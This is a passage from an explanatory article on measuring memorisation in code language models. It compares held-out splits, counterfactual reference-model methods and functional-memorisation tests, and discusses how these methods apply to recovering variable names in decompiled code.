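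The method would need different changes for decompiled code, where the variables already have placeholder names. Researchers could alter the text strings or compile the function with slightly different settings. But strings are also legitimate clues to a variable's purpose, so a sharp drop in performance after changing them would not prove that the model had recognised the function.

### Choosing a model with public training data

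All these substitutes make up for not having a list of the training data, but some models come with one. *Beyond Passing Tests* notes that the language model Olmo 3 has open training data, which allows a direct audit. StarCoder was trained largely on The Stack, a public collection of code.

Researchers could fine-tune such a model for name recovery and search its pretraining and fine-tuning data for the test functions. They could then sort the test functions into three groups: those with a decompiled copy in the fine-tuning data, those with only their source in the pretraining data, and those in neither. Comparing the last two groups would give a first estimate of how much pretraining exposure helps, provided the functions in both were about equally easy to name.

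## Can a comparison with a model that never saw the function replace the split?

DIRE's seen and unseen functions may not be equally easy to name, which makes its two scores hard to compare. Retraining the model without `file_mmap` avoids this problem because it compares two models on the same function. If only the model that trained on `file_mmap` reliably answers `fd`, it learned the name from that function, which is called counterfactual memorisation. If both models do, the name was predictable from other code.

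### How much does one training example add?

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave a formal definition for models that sort examples into classes. Applied to variable names, it is:

memorisation = *P*(right name, trained with the function) − *P*(right name, trained without it)

The definition uses probabilities because two training runs on the same data can produce models that predict different names. Suppose models get `filename` right 90% of the time if they trained on the function and 80% of the time if they didn't. Training on the function adds only 10 points, so most of the accuracy comes from generalisation. If the figures for `clos` are 80% and 10%, training on the function adds 70 points, and the model has largely memorised the name.

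Measuring this directly means retraining many times for every example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimate that a data set of 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs. At the same precision, DIRE's million training functions would take about 100 million runs. Feldman and Zhang therefore trained each model on a random subset of the data. Each example is in some subsets and missing from others, so the same models can be used for every example. They still needed 2,000 to 4,000 models for each set of images.

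Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, extended the method to text. For each of three collections of about two million documents, they trained 400 small language models, each on a random quarter of the documents, so about 100 models had trained on any given document and about 300 had not. Each document's score was the difference between the two groups' average accuracy at predicting its next token.

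Feldman and Zhang trained a network once on all the data, then retrained only its last layer on each subset. This shortcut completely failed to detect memorised examples, and they concluded that most memorisation happens in the earlier layers. Comparing two versions of GenNM tuned from the same base model would have a similar problem. Both versions share whatever the base model memorised in pretraining, so the comparison cannot reveal whether that model saw a function in pretraining.

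### Is this different from holding out a test set?

Evaluating models on a function they didn't train on is in effect a held-out test. The comparison also includes models that did train on the function. An ordinary split lacks these, so it doesn't show how a model would have done on a test function if it had trained on it.

The two approaches agree on average, but only if the training examples and the new examples are drawn in the same way from the same source. Under that condition, Feldman proved that the average memorisation of the training examples equals the expected gap between accuracy on training examples and on new ones. DIRE's seen and unseen functions don't meet the condition, so the 50-point accuracy gap between them does not estimate average memorisation.

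The comparison can also show which examples a model memorised. Zhang and colleagues found the highest scores for documents of medium difficulty. Scores were low for easy documents, which models predicted well whether or not they had trained on them, and for the hardest documents, which models failed to learn even after training on them.

Copies can also make the score too low, because a reference model that lacks one copy of a function may have trained on another. If a function occurs three times in a data set and each model trains on a random quarter of it, a model that lacks one copy still has a 44% chance of having at least one of the others. With ten copies, the chance is 92%. Zhang and colleagues found that, among documents with near-duplicates, scores fell as the number of near-duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). Anyone applying the method to DIRE's data, where functions have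 about three copies on average, would have to keep or remove all copies of a function together.

Sibling functions cause the same problem here as in an ordinary split. If the reference model trains on the rest of the project, it may learn `clos` from there, and the name will count as generalisation. Researchers still have to decide whether to leave a function, a binary or a whole project out of the reference model's training data.

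The method does offer a better way to handle near-duplicates. Researchers can use the same collection of models to measure how much training on one function improves accuracy on another, which Zhang and colleagues call counterfactual influence. In their news data, the pairs with the strongest influence were almost identical articles. For code, this measurement could replace guesses about how similar two functions must be before one reveals the other's names.

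Two models may be enough to estimate an average over many functions. *TRAP* (2026), a study of privacy in language models, points out that a single pair of models gives an unbiased estimate if each example has an even chance of being in the training data. The two-model experiment described earlier meets this condition if the halves are random. The estimate for any one function is very noisy, but the noise largely averages out over thousands of them. Two training runs could show how much of DIRE's accuracy on familiar functions comes from having seen them, though only for a model trained on half the usual data.

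### Earlier extraction studies

In the first extraction studies of code models, researchers used no reference model. They gave a model the beginning of a training file and checked whether it produced the rest. For *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2024) took passages from Python files with at least five duplicates on GitHub and kept 1,000 whose last 50 tokens a 2-billion-parameter CodeGen model could reproduce from the preceding 100. Given only the preceding 50 tokens, the largest CodeGen model for Python, with 16 billion parameters, reproduced 47% of the endings.

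That figure applies to passages chosen because a smaller model from the same family had reproduced them, so it is not the share of training code that the model memorised. Some of the endings may also have been predictable. The study's comparisons are more informative. Larger models reproduced more, and they reproduced data such as dictionaries more often than ordinary code.

*Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) added a reference model because a correct completion is often obvious. Any competent model will close the bracket after `range(10`, for example. The researchers had Gemini Ultra write 6,554 new Python programs, most of them involving cryptography, and fine-tuned a small Gemini model on them. They counted a program as memorised if this model completed it almost exactly and a model not trained on those programs did not. In the subset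 used to test for whole passages, the rate was 17.6%. The rate was 0.9% when the programs were used only to train a reward model, which scores a code model's suggestions.

Using new programs made it much easier to be sure the reference model hadn't seen them. But the fine-tuned model had also trained on thousands of similar programs from the same source, so part of the 17.6% may come from familiarity with their style.

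### Testing behaviour instead of text

A model can reproduce a function's logic in different words, and comparing the text will miss this. Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues looked for such cases in *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*. They tested four open models: two sizes of Olmo 3 (32 billion and 7 billion parameters), StarCoder (15 billion) and CrystalCoder (7 billion).

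An exact reference model would have required pretraining each of these models again. *Learned, Then Lost* (2026), for example, used 32 complete training runs to measure the effect of adding a single 194-token passage to one batch of pretraining data. Meeus and colleagues avoided this by using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The reference model was a checkpoint from before a late stage of training, and the target was one from after it. They took the test functions from the data used in between.

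The test worked as follows:

1. Take functions of 10 to 50 lines in Python, Java, C, Rust or Go. Use a language model to select those with meaningful logic, such as a company's pricing rules.
2. Give the target and reference models the function's first line, which states its name and parameters, and up to 250 tokens of the code before it. Have each model write the rest.
3. Have a coding agent run the original and both generated versions on the same ten or so inputs.
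4. Calculate the share of inputs on which each generated version behaves exactly like the original.

The third step is difficult because most functions depend on other code, files or online services. The agent, Claude Code, built a substitute environment for each function and recorded return values, errors, printed text and changes to files. A result counted only if the original function ran on at least eight inputs that covered at least 80% of its lines and produced at least two different outcomes. The agent met this standard for about 90% of functions, while the best method without an agent worked for 12.8% of Python functions.

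### One function, three conditions

One training function, `calculate_commission_rate`, takes a city and a sales volume and returns a salesperson's commission rate. It contains rates for Sofia, Varna and Plovdiv, three cities in Bulgaria. The models received only the function's first line, which mentions neither Bulgaria nor any rates.

The larger Olmo 3 model wrote a function with the same three cities and their rates, but organised the code differently. The reference model wrote one for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago and Houston. A few inputs, worked out from the published code, show how the versions compare:

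| Input | Original | Target's version | Reference's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varna, sales of 800 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Plovdiv, sales of 20,000 | 14.5% | 14.5% | 0% |
| London, sales of 400 | Error | 0% | 0% |
| Varna, sales of −5 | Error | 4.5% | 0% |

The function counts as memorised because it meets all three conditions. BLEU measures text overlap by counting shared runs of one to four tokens, and ranges from 0 to 1.

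| Condition | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The target's version behaves like the original | At least 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Its text differs from the original | BLEU below 0.75 | 0.26 |
| The reference's version behaves differently | Below 0.8 | 0.00 |

The target is unlikely to have produced those cities and rates without having seen them. But the function only just qualifies. The two versions differ on invalid inputs, and if the agent had tried one more invalid input and one fewer valid one, the score would have been 0.7 and the function would not have qualified. Whether a function qualifies therefore depends partly on which inputs the agent happens to choose.

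### How often did it happen?

| Model | Functions reproduced in behaviour but not in text |
|---|---|
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 1.0–3.4% |
| Olmo 3, 7 billion parameters | 0.7–2.8% |
| StarCoder and CrystalCoder | 0.3–0.5% |

The ranges for Olmo 3 cover different languages and data sets. The larger model had the highest rates in C and Rust, and about half as many cases in Java and Go. Both versions of Olmo 3 trained on the same data, so the difference between them suggests that larger models memorise more. The lower rates for StarCoder and CrystalCoder are harder to interpret, because weaker models write fewer working functions of any kind.

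Comparing text would have missed 92.2% of the functions whose behaviour the larger Olmo 3 model reproduced. About two thirds of its almost word-for-word copies did not behave like the originals. In one case, the model copied a function that looks up book ratings but replaced a hard-coded access key with a variable, and the copy scored zero for behaviour.

### What the reference model changes

A reference model is most clearly useful for measuring near-verbatim copying. On one set of 5,000 Python functions, the larger Olmo 3 model reproduced 1.6% almost word for word, while the reference model reproduced 1.2% without having trained on that data set. Only 0.5% of the functions met the counterfactual test. Without the reference model, the rate of memorisation would have appeared more than three times as high. The other reproduced functions were either predictable or already familiar to both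 models from earlier training.

The target reproduced about 80 functions and the reference about 60. If the target alone reproduced 25, both models reproduced 55 and the reference alone reproduced five. Training on a function can hardly explain why a model stopped reproducing it, so those five are probably chance differences between the two checkpoints, and some of the 25 may be too.

For behaviour, this problem is larger. The bigger Olmo 3 model matched the behaviour of 8.1% of the C functions, and its reference matched up to 6.3%, a difference of about 1.8 points. Yet 3.4% of the C functions counted as memorised. The reference must therefore have matched some functions that the target got wrong, amounting to at least 1.6% of all the C functions. The published rate counts only the functions that the target matched and the reference missed, whereas the definition used by Zhang and colleagues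 also subtracts the reverse cases. By that definition, the effect of the extra training on C functions is about 1.8 points rather than 3.4.

### Was the reference model similar enough?

The target also had more training in general and is better at programming. It solved 51.2% of the problems in the HumanEval benchmark, compared with 37.2% for the reference. It might therefore have written some functions correctly that the reference could not, even without training on them. Meeus and colleagues acknowledge this and tried to limit it by withholding descriptions of what each function should do and by choosing functions whose details would be hard to guess.

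That selection was imperfect. The language model was supposed to exclude programming exercises, including those from Advent of Code, an annual set of puzzles. But one of the paper's examples of memorised logic solves a puzzle from the 2016 edition, by searching for MD5 hashes that begin with five zeros and building a password from the characters that follow. Many versions of solutions to such puzzles are widely available online.

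The paper's figures suggest that this is common. Python functions that the larger model reproduced only in behaviour had an average of 83 training functions with similar meaning but different text, compared with 14 for functions it did not reproduce. The paper shows three of the close relatives of `calculate_commission_rate`. A model retrained with only that function removed might still learn the Bulgarian rates from the others. The function would then have a low score under Zhang and colleagues' definition. The study measures the effect of training on a whole additional data set, which is useful to know but is not the effect of a single function.

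The comparison can also err in the opposite direction, by missing memorised functions, because of the reference model's own training data. Some of the test code, including all the C, Java, Rust and Go functions for Olmo 3, came from a collection that the model had trained on before the reference checkpoint. If both models had memorised a function, the test counted it as not memorised. For these languages, the results measure only the effect of further exposure.

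The percentages also apply to an unusual selection of code, since only 7% to 10% of the sampled functions passed the filter for meaningful logic. Simpler functions might be easier to reproduce, but a reference model would reproduce more of them too, so the rate for all code could be higher or lower.

### Does a low rate mean that test scores are safe?

A rate of 3.4% or less does not rule out a substantial effect of memorisation on test scores, because writing out a whole function from its first line is much harder than most tests of code models. In name recovery, the model receives the whole body, which may prompt it to recall names that it couldn't produce from the first line alone. Popular test problems are also likely to have far more copies online than the average function.

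Slight memorisation of many examples can also raise a score substantially, even if no example crosses a threshold. In the news data used by Zhang and colleagues, the models predicted 47.6% of tokens correctly in documents they had trained on and 31.1% in new ones, a gap of 16.5 points. But 85% of the documents never had a memorisation score above 0.2. A test that counted only strongly memorised documents would have counted few, although nearly every document contributed to the gap. These models trained for 60 passes through their data, far more than usual for large language models, so the gap is not typical.

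### Could this work for variable names?

The behaviour test is no use for name recovery, because renaming a variable doesn't change what a function does. The comparison with a reference model still works, and exact-match accuracy can replace running the code.

For a model such as DIRE, which learned only from its own training set, researchers can run the two-model experiment. For a pretrained model, they could take Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after a late stage of training and fine-tune both on the same decompiled functions. They would then test both on functions whose source code was in the late-stage data, and on functions whose source neither had seen:

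effect of exposure = (target − reference, on exposed functions) − (target − reference, on new functions)

Subtracting the target's lead over the comparison model on new functions from its lead on exposed functions removes the advantage it has from being a better model. If the target led by 7 points on the exposed functions and by 4 on the new ones, exposure would account for about 3 points. This assumes that being a better model helps the target equally on both groups, which is a weaker assumption than assuming both groups are equally easy to name.

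The new functions in this calculation are an ordinary held-out set, so researchers would still have to find them and check them for copies. Comparison with a reference model can show how much exposure raised a score, but researchers still need code that neither model has seen.
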